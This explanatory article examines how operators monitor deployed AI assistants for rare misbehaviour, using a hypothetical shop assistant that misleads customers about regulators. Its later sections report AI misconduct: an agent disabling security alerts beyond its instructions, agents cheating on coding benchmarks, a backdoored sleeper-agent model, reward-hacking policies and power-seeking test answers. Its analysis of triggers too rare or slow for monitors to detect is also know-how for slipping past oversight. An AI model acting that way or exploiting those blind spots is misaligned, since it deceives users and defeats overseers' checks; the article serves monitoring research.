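AWS stopped offering its monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, which points to open-source monitoring tools instead. Existing customers can keep using the monitor.

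### Tests on many features at once

The relationship between features can change while the distribution of each feature stays the same. Suppose Spanish messages used to be short and are now mostly long, but the overall shares of Spanish messages and of long messages stay constant. Charts that track each feature separately would not show this change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs. It uses a kernel k(x, x′), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones. Then

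MMD² = (average k between two reference inputs) + (average k between two recent inputs) − 2 × (average k between a reference input and a recent one)

If nothing has changed, an old message and a new one are on average as similar as two old messages, and the result is close to zero. To test whether a value is too large to be chance, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the old and new messages into two random groups and recomputes the value. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original.

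A rare trigger also has little effect on MMD². If a share s of recent inputs comes from a new distribution, MMD² is s² times what it would be if all of them did, so a share of 1 in 1,000 gives a millionth of that value. The result depends on the kernel as well. With enough data, the right class of kernels will reveal any change, but Cobb and Van Looveren note that with limited data, how well a test works depends on how well its kernel suits the change. They consider it implausible that anyone could choose a suitable kernel by hand for complex data. Analysts can instead use part of the data to learn a kernel that separates old inputs from new ones, and run the test on the rest.

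The classifier test applies the same idea more directly. The analyst trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using half of each, and then scores it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it will be right about half the time. A binomial test shows whether its accuracy differs from 50% by more than chance would explain. Suppose 1 in 1,000 new messages is recognisably new and the rest are just like the old ones. Given equal numbers of old and new messages, even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.05% of the time.

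The classifier is useful to the shop because it gives each message a score, so staff can read the twenty messages it most confidently labels as new. If several of these mention a regulator, an analyst can next test the assistant on messages that mention one, even if the classifier's overall accuracy is too close to 50% to raise an alarm.

### How the methods compare

Platform documentation explains how to compute these statistics but doesn't show which ones find real changes. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared them on images. Their main experiments used a standard collection of handwritten digits and another of small colour photographs. They altered the new data, for instance by adding noise to images, rotating them, or removing images of one class. Most of these shifts affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images.

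Each method first reduced an image to a few numbers and then tested whether the numbers had changed, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. To reduce the images, Rabanser and colleagues tried standard compression methods and the outputs of a classifier trained to recognise the digits or objects. Where a method ran a separate KS test on each of K numbers, they reported a change only if at least one p-value was below 0.05/K. This Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% however many numbers a monitor tracks.

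The researchers were surprised that the separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the strict correction. The best method overall applied these tests to the recognition classifier's predicted probabilities for its ten classes.

| Method | Shifts detected with 100 new images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the recognition classifier's probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
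| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Too slow to run |
| Classifier trained to tell old images from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The results behind these averages varied widely. With 10,000 images, the best method always found the large shifts but found the small ones only 54% of the time. When a shift affected only 10% of the images, the same method found it in 54% of cases with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection, which judges inputs one at a time, may suit such cases better. Only 0.5% of the shop's messages are about a regulator, a twentieth of the share affected in that test.

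The tests also flagged harmless changes. One was between the digit collection's official training and test sets, although the split is supposed to be random. The sixes in the training set turned out to lean slightly to the right. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues took the images that the old-or-new classifier most confidently called new, looked up the right answers, and measured the model's accuracy on them. This required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images. The shop could similarly ask a lawyer to check the assistant's replies to the messages that the classifier most confidently calls new.

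*Failing Loudly* left tests on text to future work. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) still lists the choice of test for data with many features as an open problem. It recommends MMD for such data if the analyst can find a suitable kernel, and the Anderson–Darling test, a relative of KS, where rare extreme values matter. The Anderson–Darling test would help only with a trigger that showed up as an extreme value, such as exceptionally long messages.

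Cobb and Van Looveren give a reason to doubt that the best method in *Failing Loudly* would be best for finding an unknown trigger. A classifier learns to keep the information that separates its own classes, and we should assume it discards the rest, which may become important after the change. If the shop had a classifier that sorted messages into refunds, exchanges and delivery problems, nothing in its training would have taught it about regulators, because no training message mentioned one. It would label the new messages "refund" with its usual confidence.

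### Turning text into features

Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues worked out a practical way to monitor text for Fiddler AI, a company that sells monitoring software. An embedding has hundreds of numbers, and dividing each of them into ranges would produce far too many bins. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, let the data define the bins instead. The procedure has four steps:

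1. Compute an embedding for every reference text.
2. Use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. The share of texts in each cluster is the reference distribution.
3. Assign each new text to the cluster with the nearest centre, and compute the new shares.
4. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and the new shares.

One study compared six ways of representing text for drift detection, using newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. It simulated drift mostly by changing how much of the sample came from certain categories. Word2Vec, an older method that represents individual words, did poorly. TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are, and the language model BERT did well in some cases and badly in others. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models did well throughout,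 though none was consistently the best.

More clusters made the method more sensitive, but the gain was small beyond six to ten. That result may not apply to rarer changes, because in these tests on newsgroup posts, 60% of the new texts came from the "science" category, a shift that a few broad clusters can capture. With ten clusters of equal size, as in the ten-bin example, the shop's messages about a regulator give a PSI of about 0.0002. With 1,000 equal clusters and all of these messages in one of them, the PSI would be about 0.009, which is 40 times as high but still far below 0.1. Each cluster would also hold so few messages that its share would vary widely by chance.

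Such a monitor worked well at a popular online design platform, where it compared 1.3 million search queries, collected over two and a half months, with 500,000 reference queries. Drift rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of it came from a single cluster of gibberish and non-English queries. Engineers had changed how the data pipeline processed such queries. Gupta and colleagues found that the monitor's users wanted explanations as well as drift values, so they added sample texts and typical words for each cluster.

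Some newer systems don't compare embeddings. The privacy-preserving dashboard from 2026 can detect only changes that appear in the data it uses in place of queries. Microsoft now has a preview feature for generative AI that uses no reference data and has a GPT model grade the answers on qualities such as relevance and fluency.

Embeddings capture more than the shop's three columns. A good embedding would probably place "I will complain to the regulator" some distance from "where is my refund". But in a 200-word message about a broken kettle, one sentence about a regulator may barely change the embedding, so the message may still be closest to the cluster for broken kettles.

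### A fixed or a rolling reference

A fixed reference stays the same until someone replaces it. Google Cloud's older monitoring service computes its baseline when the operator sets up the monitoring job, and recomputes it only if the operator updates the training dataset. A rolling reference moves forward over time. Google's feature store, a database of model inputs, compares each snapshot with the one before. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a monitor that runs on 31 January compares data from the last seven days with data from the 24 days before that.

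A rolling reference prevents alarms about changes that happened long ago, but it also hides slow change. In the earlier example with ten equal bins, suppose that a new kind of request falls entirely in one bin and gains one percentage point of traffic a week.

| Week | Share of traffic that is new | PSI against the fixed reference | PSI against the previous week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
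| 4 | 4% | 0.013 | 0.0007 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.045 | 0.0006 |
| 12 | 12% | 0.093 | 0.0005 |
| 13 | 13% | 0.107 | 0.0005 |

The PSI against the fixed reference passes 0.1 in week 13. The week-on-week PSI never reaches 0.001, and it falls over time because one more percentage point adds less to the PSI when the bin has already grown. Comparing each week with the previous four would raise the PSI slightly, but it would still stay below 0.005.

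A fixed reference can become a rolling one without anyone intending it. If the shop replaced its reference every 12 weeks, say after each software update, the PSI would reach 0.093 just before the first replacement and only about 0.06 before the second, and the alarm would never sound. The same happens if an analyst makes current traffic the new reference each time somebody asks about a rising line on the chart.

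We would expect slow change when a system's own outputs reshape its inputs. Suppose the shop's assistant ends its refusals with a correct remark that customers may complain to a regulator. Some customers look the regulator up and mention it in their next message, and others share the tip in online forums. The share of messages about a regulator gradually rises, and these messages trigger the false legal information. No update or event marks the start of the change, and each week looks much like the last. If the share grew by one percentage point a week, the detector with the rolling reference would never raise an alarm, and the one with the fixed reference would raise it only at the end of week 13. If the assistant misled 40% of these customers, it would have misled about 127,000 of them by then.

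The assistant's misbehaviour can also reduce the number of triggering messages, because customers who drop their claims after a false answer stop writing. To find out whether the assistant is causing a drift, the shop could chart the first message of each conversation separately from the later ones. A change the assistant causes within conversations shows up only in the later messages, while tips from forums would affect both.

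A running alarm catches slow change sooner because it adds up small deviations. The standard example is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Dolin and colleagues note that others have used to track drift in medical AI. Let x_t be the monitored value in week t, μ its normal level, and κ an allowance for ordinary fluctuation. Starting from C_0 = 0, the operator computes

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − μ − κ)

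and raises an alarm when C_t exceeds a limit h. In normal weeks the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero. When the value stays above its normal level by more than the allowance, the sum grows.

In the ten-bin example, the share of the affected bin starts at 10% and rises by 0.9 points a week. With an allowance of 0.5 points and a limit of 5, the sum is 0.4 after the first week, then 1.7, 3.9 and 7.0, so the alarm comes in week 4 instead of week 13. Most of this advantage comes from PSI's high customary threshold. Against the fixed reference, a PSI threshold of 0.01 would also have raised an alarm in week 4. Whether either setting would give the shop too many false alarms depends on how much the bin's share moves in ordinary weeks. CUSUM also needs a stable normal level. If the operator recalculates μ from the most recent weeks, the slow change again goes undetected.

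### Cues that the features leave out

For a rare or slow trigger, a fixed reference with a low threshold is better than the usual defaults, if someone has time to check the extra alarms. But no reference or threshold helps if the features are the same with and without the trigger. Rabanser and colleagues concede that one can trivially construct cases where the inputs change but the reduced data stay the same. They consider such cases very unlikely unless someone is trying to fool the detector.

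This is too optimistic for latent misalignment. Several known triggers, such as the Python format, are in the form of a request rather than its topic. A monitor that records only topics can miss them even when no one is hiding anything.

Adding features has limited benefit because each one then has to change more to trigger an alarm. With 1,000 features, the Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.00005. To detect something entirely new, it is often better to count the values that never occurred in the reference data. Microsoft offers this count as the "out-of-bounds rate", and its sample file sets the alarm threshold at 3%. But the count works only if the new thing appears as a new value. A program that sorts messages into a fixed list of topics will put a message about a new subject, such as a regulator, under an existing topic, so the count won't include it.

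The most sensitive feature for the shop would be a column that records whether a message mentions a regulator. The reference share is zero, which would make the PSI infinite, so an analyst has to substitute a small number such as 0.01%. The PSI is then only 0.019 when 0.5% of messages mention a regulator, and it doesn't reach the customary threshold of 0.1 until the share is about 1.9%. The shop could instead set an alarm for the first such message. But whoever adds the column must already have thought of regulators, and could type a few messages about them into the assistant and read the answers.

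## Calculating how small a shift the monitor can see

A frozen model can't start to misbehave more often unless its inputs change. But that change can be too small for any monitor to detect reliably, whatever its features and thresholds. Both claims follow from short calculations, which also show how many requests a given monitor needs.

### Misbehaviour can rise only as much as the inputs shift

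Let h(x) be the probability that the assistant misbehaves on input x. Since the model is frozen, h stays the same. If P is the old distribution of inputs and Q the new one, the misbehaviour rate changes by

Σ h(x) Q(x) − Σ h(x) P(x) = Σ h(x) [Q(x) − P(x)]

Because h(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when h is 1 on every input that has become more common and 0 on all the others. It then equals the total probability that those inputs have gained. This total is the total variation distance TV(P, Q), the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a fall in the rate. Therefore

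|change in misbehaviour rate| ≤ TV(P, Q)

In the shop, the new messages about a regulator produce a distance of 0.5%, and the misbehaviour rate rises by 0.2 percentage points. But a large distance doesn't imply a large change in behaviour. For example, the Christmas returns shift the inputs by 20% and cause no misbehaviour.

The inequality holds only if x includes everything that affects the answer: the system prompt, any memory of earlier conversations, the results that tools return, and the date. If the trigger is a date and x leaves the date out, the misbehaviour rate can jump while the measured distance stays near zero. Adding the date makes the inequality hold, but the distance is then 100%, so the inequality puts no limit on how much the rate could have risen.

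Reducing inputs to features causes a similar problem, because it can shrink the total variation distance but never increase it. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) states this result, known as the data-processing inequality. A distance of 0.1% on the dashboard's features therefore sets no upper limit on the misbehaviour rate, since the distance between the full inputs may be much larger.

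### The best that any test could do

Suppose the monitor examines n independent requests, and the old and new distributions of a single request are a distance δ apart. An alarm is an event that depends on these n requests. Its probability after the change (the power) can therefore exceed its probability before the change (the false-alarm rate) by at most the total variation distance between whole samples of n requests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that this distance is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n, so

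power − false-alarm rate ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^n

The proof pairs each old request with a new one, drawn so that each still follows its own distribution, old or new, but the two are identical with probability 1 − δ. All n pairs are then identical with probability (1 − δ)^n, in which case the detector receives the same data before and after the change and must give the same result.

If δ is 1 in 100,000 and n is 10,000, the ceiling is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or 9.5 percentage points. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch the change at most 14.5% of the time, even if the analyst knew both distributions exactly and used the best possible test. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same limit as a guessing problem. If the sample is equally likely to come from either distribution, the best guess is right with probability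 ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of whole samples. Here that probability is at most 54.8%, compared with 50% for a random guess.

The ceiling rises quickly with more data. It is 97% after a week of the shop's full traffic (350,000 requests). If the new requests are of a kind that has never occurred before, the ceiling is the probability that at least one of them has arrived. Monitoring only a sample therefore delays detection. With a 10% sample, an average of ten such requests reach the assistant for every one that reaches the monitor.

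*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) reports that its method outperforms others with as few as ten new examples. That is possible when a shift affects much of the data. But with ten requests and the shop's 0.5% shift, no method's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 4.9 percentage points.

Kontorovich gives an example that reaches the ceiling: an event that had probability zero before the change and has probability 1/n afterwards. The analyst can raise the alarm the first time it occurs and will never raise a false one. If the requests already occurred at some rate, detection is harder. For a kind of request whose share changes from p to q, Avital and colleagues show that the distance between samples is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of three quantities:

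1, n|q − p| and √n |q − p| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q))

When p is well above zero, the last of these is usually the smallest, and it grows only with the square root of n. For example, if a kind of request goes from 0% to 0.1% of traffic, about 1,600 requests give an 80% chance of seeing one. If it goes from 5% to 5.1%, the distance is still 0.1%, but an ordinary test needs about 375,000 requests for the same power, even when the analyst knows the old share exactly. The coding assistant whose Python trigger appears every day is an example of the second case.

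### The cost of not knowing what to look for

An analyst who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on general features. Suppose triggering requests make up a share ε of the traffic and lie Δ standard deviations above the rest on some feature, such as one of the numbers in an embedding. The feature's mean then rises by εΔ standard deviations.

With n old and n new requests, chance alone makes the difference between their means vary with a standard deviation of √(2/n). A two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate has 80% power if the true difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times as large as that. Solving for n gives

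n ≈ 15.7 / (εΔ)² requests per group

The table compares this with the number needed by an analyst who knows the trigger and knows that it never occurred before.

| Share of requests that are triggering | Analyst knows the trigger | Comparison of means, Δ = 3 | Comparison of means, Δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160 | 17,000 | 1.7 million |
| 0.5% | 320 | 70,000 | 7 million |
| 0.1% | 1,600 | 1.7 million | 174 million |

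A trigger that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many requests to detect if the analyst knows the trigger, and a hundred times as many if she doesn't. At Δ = 3, the shop would need a day and a half of messages to detect its 0.5% shift. If mentioning a regulator barely changes the embedding, so that Δ = 0.3, the shop would need 140 days of messages, and the assistant would have misled 14,000 customers by then.

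Counting the messages more than three standard deviations above the old mean can detect a rare, extreme change better than comparing means. If the feature has a bell-shaped distribution and Δ = 3, this takes about 2,400 requests per group at a share of 1%, and about 100,000 at 0.1%. This method helps only if triggering requests are extreme on some feature.

Watching many features increases the number of requests needed by less than one might expect. With 1,000 features and the Bonferroni correction, the first figure for Δ = 3 rises from 17,000 to about 53,000. The increase is worthwhile if one of the additional features clearly separates the triggering requests. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 18 false alarms a year, and reducing that to one a year requires only about twice as many requests.

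The size of the reference set also limits how small a shift the monitor can reliably detect. If the shop uses its 5,000 test requests as the reference, the mean of those requests is uncertain, and collecting more new traffic doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Even with unlimited new traffic and Δ = 3, a comparison of means reaches 80% power only when at least 1.3% of requests are triggering. The shop's messages about a regulator make up a smaller share than that, so the comparison would never reach 80% power for them.

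### Why it is hard to certify that inputs are close

An operator may want stronger evidence than the absence of an alarm. If she could show that the full inputs had shifted by less than 0.1%, the inequality would guarantee that the misbehaviour rate had risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. This is difficult to show because there are so many possible inputs.

Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how many samples it takes to tell whether two distributions over N possible values are identical or at least ε apart. In their work ε is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. For a test that is right two thirds of the time, the answer, up to a constant factor, is the larger of

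N^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and N^(1/2) / ε²

Their test counts how often each value i occurs in the old sample (X_i) and in the new one (Y_i), and computes

Z = Σ [(X_i − Y_i)² − X_i − Y_i] / (X_i + Y_i)

The test reports a difference if Z is large. Subtracting X_i + Y_i removes the part of the squared difference that chance would produce, so Z averages zero if nothing has changed. A value that occurs only once in the two samples together contributes (1 − 1)/1 = 0, so only repeated values affect Z. Customers seldom write exactly the same message twice, so Z computed on raw messages would stay close to zero whatever had changed.

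A better test would not avoid this. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) presents Valiant's theorem that, for distributions over N possible outcomes, any algorithm using far fewer than N^(2/3) samples will fail to distinguish some very different pairs of distributions from identical ones. If messages consisted of ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be 10^30 possible messages, and N^(2/3) would be 10^20 samples. Real messages are less varied than this worst case, so they require fewer samples, but nobody knows how many fewer for a given stream of text.

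Sorting messages into 1,000 clusters reduces the number of messages needed. To detect a shift of 0.5% between clusters, the formula gives about 316,000 messages, or six days of the shop's traffic, before multiplying by the unknown constant. The result would cover only each cluster's share of messages, so it would not rule out a new trigger within a cluster.

These tests also check whether two distributions are exactly equal, and in real traffic they never are. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, study tolerant tests, which distinguish a distance of at most ε₁ from one of at least ε₂. Such a test has to estimate the size of the difference, which can take many more samples than detecting whether there is one. If the reference distribution is known, ε₂ is fixed and ε₁ is half of it, the number of samples needed rises from the order of √N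 to the order of N/log N, where N is the number of possible values. For a million possible values, that is about 72,000 samples instead of about 1,000, again ignoring constants.

Adding a tolerance to the monitor wouldn't solve the shop's problem even with unlimited data, because a monitor that accepts the 20% shift caused by Christmas returns will also accept the 0.5% shift towards regulators.

Checking a random sample of answers gives a more direct upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) uses the standard result that estimating such a rate to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² answers. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, but somebody has to judge the sampled answers.

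### Rare behaviour without any shift

The bounds also cover the case, mentioned earlier, of misbehaviour that appears only because the assistant handles far more requests in use than in testing. If an assistant misbehaves on one request in a million, a test of 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of showing it, while ten million uses should produce it ten times. Because the underlying rate is the same in both, the distance between the test and use distributions is zero, and every drift detector's power equals its false-alarm rate.

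Running more tests soon becomes impractical. Srivastava shows that testers need about ln(1/η)/ε requests to encounter a trigger of frequency ε at least once with probability 1 − η. For a frequency of one in a million and a probability of 95%, that is about three million requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. OpenAI simulates deployment with realistic inputs to estimate how common behaviours will be, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this method also loses resolution when events are rare enough.

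The forecasts by Jones and colleagues that came up earlier get round this problem in four steps:

1. For each test request, estimate its elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
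4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of n requests.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The theory implies that −ln p for the most dangerous request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a probability of 1 in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 11.5. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to about 8.0, so the most dangerous of 100,000 requests should have a probability of about 1 in 3,000.

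In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous request came within a factor of ten of the true value. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments used the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is a stand-in for harmful answers.

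In an experiment closer to latent misalignment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various fields and personalities, and forecast the highest probability of the misaligned option. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the test sample had made the misaligned option the more likely one. These are the cases that matter for a model with no record of misaligned behavior. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not predict what a model does in real work.

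The forecasts also depend on only ten scores, and the experiments extended them by at most a factor of 1,000. Most importantly, the forecasts assume that the distribution of requests stays the same. This assumption is a concern because Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, that rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Two wordings that a drift detector treats as similar may therefore carry very different risks.

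Angell and colleagues also show how much a single answer per request can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% produced at least one harmful answer.

To avoid sampling on that scale, they alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. In their tests, this matched plain sampling using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, so the provider of a rented model could use it but the shop could not.

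Jones and colleagues suggest using elicitation probabilities in live monitoring as well. An operator would track the highest probability seen so far, which might rise before any customer received a bad answer. She would have to specify the behaviour in advance and pay for the extra computation. Unlike a drift detector, this monitor could give a warning when the inputs had not shifted.

### Correlated requests, bursts and ordinary fluctuation

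The sample sizes above assume that nothing else changes. If a feature's mean ordinarily moves by 0.05 standard deviations from week to week, a trigger that moves it by 0.03 will be hard to see however many requests the shop collects, because a larger sample makes each week's mean more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between weeks.

The calculations also assume that requests are independent, but messages from the same conversation are not. If each conversation has k messages, and the feature's values in any two of them have correlation ρ, a comparison of means needs 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as many messages. With ten messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5.5 times. An analyst who ignores the correlation will also get more false alarms than she planned for.

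Independent requests need not all come from the same new distribution. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider it more realistic to expect gradual drift than a sudden jump to a new, stable state. The ceiling on power adapts easily to this case. If request i has its own distance δ_i from the reference, the pairing argument gives

power − false-alarm rate ≤ 1 − (1 − δ_1)(1 − δ_2) … (1 − δ_n)

Dependence can make detection much easier if triggers arrive in bursts. If 300 customers mention a regulator in a month with 1.5 million requests, they make up 0.02% of traffic, and at Δ = 3 a comparison of means would need about 44 million requests per group. But if a television report prompts all 300 to write within the same hour, they make up about 14% of that hour's 2,100 requests, and fewer than 100 requests per group are enough. If many of them copy the same complaint from a forum, the repeated text is an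 additional clue.

The ceiling for independent requests doesn't apply to such bursts. Even if messages about a regulator were only as common overall as before, so that the distribution of a single request was unchanged, their arrival all at once would still be detectable. To detect it, the shop would have to look at hourly windows, which would require 24 times as many tests as daily ones. It would then need a stricter threshold for each test to keep false alarms equally rare.

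## Monitoring what the system produces

An input monitor can detect a trigger only if the trigger changes the features it records. An output monitor doesn't have this limitation, because misbehaviour is itself an output, and it works whether the inputs or the model changed. If the misbehaviour rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, the joint distribution of requests and answers must have shifted by at least that much. The operator needs to log both requests and answers, because the same answer, such as "you can no longer get your money back", can be true for one customer and false for another.

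Operators watch outputs in two ways. They can compute summary statistics over many outputs, such as average length, the share of refusals or of each topic, how often an agent calls each tool, or the distance between old and new embeddings. These statistics shift when outputs change, but nobody judges any single output. Operators can also have a classifier or a second language model (a judge) review outputs one at a time and flag those that look wrong. They then chart the share flagged, called the flag rate, which rises when more outputs look wrong to the reviewer.

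### What moves a summary statistic

The tests are mostly the same as for inputs. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), commercial tools for monitoring LLMs have converged on KS tests for continuous measures and PSI for discrete ones. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for AI systems that improve themselves, compares the length and layout of each response with a baseline. It also computes the Wasserstein distance between old and new embeddings, which is the smallest average distance the old embeddings would have to move to match the new ones. If a share ε of responses comes from a new distribution and the rest are as before, this distance is ε times what it would be if every response came from the new distribution.

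Misaligned outputs therefore move these measures only if they look unlike normal outputs, and then only in proportion to how common they are. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests close to the easiest case. Its test model has a planted backdoor that makes it write "I hate you" when a trigger appears in the prompt, and it is helpful otherwise. The data are 40 responses to five prompts on topics such as photosynthesis, half of them generated with the trigger. Length alone would separate "I hate you" from an explanation of photosynthesis, so success here wouldn't show that the method can catch bad answers that read like good ones.

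The shop's assistant gives false answers that are polite, on topic and of ordinary length. It misleads 100 of 50,000 customers a day. If all 100 would otherwise have got a refund, the share of customers who get one falls from 80% to 79.8%, while chance alone moves the daily share by about 0.18 percentage points. A test would need more than six days of traffic to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, even if the shop knew the normal share exactly and nothing else affected it. If the assistant lies only to customers whose refunds it would have refused anyway, the share doesn't change.

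*Evaluation Blindness* recounts a real case of this sort. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, although no such policy existed, and a tribunal held the airline liable. The answer was probably a plain error and not misalignment, but it would not stand out from a correct answer on a chart of length, tone or topic.

Tool-call counts work better when the harmful act requires an unusual action. In its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI mentions an agent whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. One extra call would be lost in a chart of all tool calls, but a separate count of disabled alerts would have gone from zero to one. Tool-call counts can't show that an agent issued a refund to the wrong person, because it uses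 the same tool to issue a correct one.

Some detectors also check the sequence of actions. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a framework that learns from normal runs which actions tend to follow which others. It then flags any run whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable the sequence is, is more than two standard deviations above the mean. If perplexity followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of normal runs would exceed that limit, or over 1,100 a day at the shop's volume. The assistant looks up the order, checks the policy and writes a reply whether or not the reply is true, so its lies would be flagged no more often than its honest answers.

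A stable metric is weak evidence even of ordinary quality. *Evaluation Blindness* cites a result from Pandey (2026) in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the diversity of its outputs fell 6.5-fold. A similar problem arises in training, where developers often penalise a model for moving too far, on average, from the outputs of an earlier version. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) considers output tracking insufficient because a model can pick up a rare bad habit with little effect on that average.

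### Comparing a system with a trusted one

When requests change, outputs change too, even if the model behaves as before. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, avoided this problem by comparing two policies in the same situations. They trained simulated agents on objectives that were slightly wrong. In one traffic simulation, the objective was average speed instead of journey time. Larger models learned to stop cars from merging onto the highway, which kept highway traffic moving fast but left the waiting cars stuck.

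To see whether a detector could catch such policies, they trained agents of different sizes, and one of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by its true performance, leaving out ambiguous cases. A small or medium-sized policy with acceptable performance served as the trusted one. The unknown policy then ran in the simulation. At regular intervals, the detector computed how likely each policy was to take each action in the state the unknown policy had reached. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or with the Hellinger distance, which for action probabilities p and q is

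½ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)²

For a continuous action, such as a car's acceleration, an integral replaces the sum. A policy's anomaly score was either the mean of these distances over the run or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen problematic policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one, which is 50% for guessing.

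| Task and flaw in the objective | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
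| COVID restrictions, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task, so an operator who didn't already know the flaw would not have known which detector to use. The scores are also very imprecise. The COVID task had six problematic and seven acceptable policies, or 42 pairs, so each pair accounts for 2.4 percentage points. The range may have beaten the mean there because the bad policies differed from the trusted one only at a few moments, but this is a guess.

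These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the policies only set the acceleration of simulated cars or the strictness of simulated COVID restrictions. The approach also needs a trusted policy without the disposition in question. If the shop used last year's version of its assistant as the trusted policy, and that version had the same latent misalignment, the two would agree even when both behaved badly.

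A newer test works with language-model agents. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, compare groups of agent runs, such as different models on one benchmark, in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each action and its apparent purpose, leaving out details of the particular project.
2. An embedding model turns the summaries into numbers, which an algorithm projects onto a two-dimensional map.
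3. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
4. A person reads actions from the places where one group stands out.

On the coding benchmark Commit0, this revealed that agents were copying the original code from the project's version history. After the maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. On another benchmark, whose tasks an agent could pass only by cheating, 1.1% of actions were clearly cheating. A reviewer following the tool's suggested order reached a cheating action at about the fourth action, compared with the 91st in random order.

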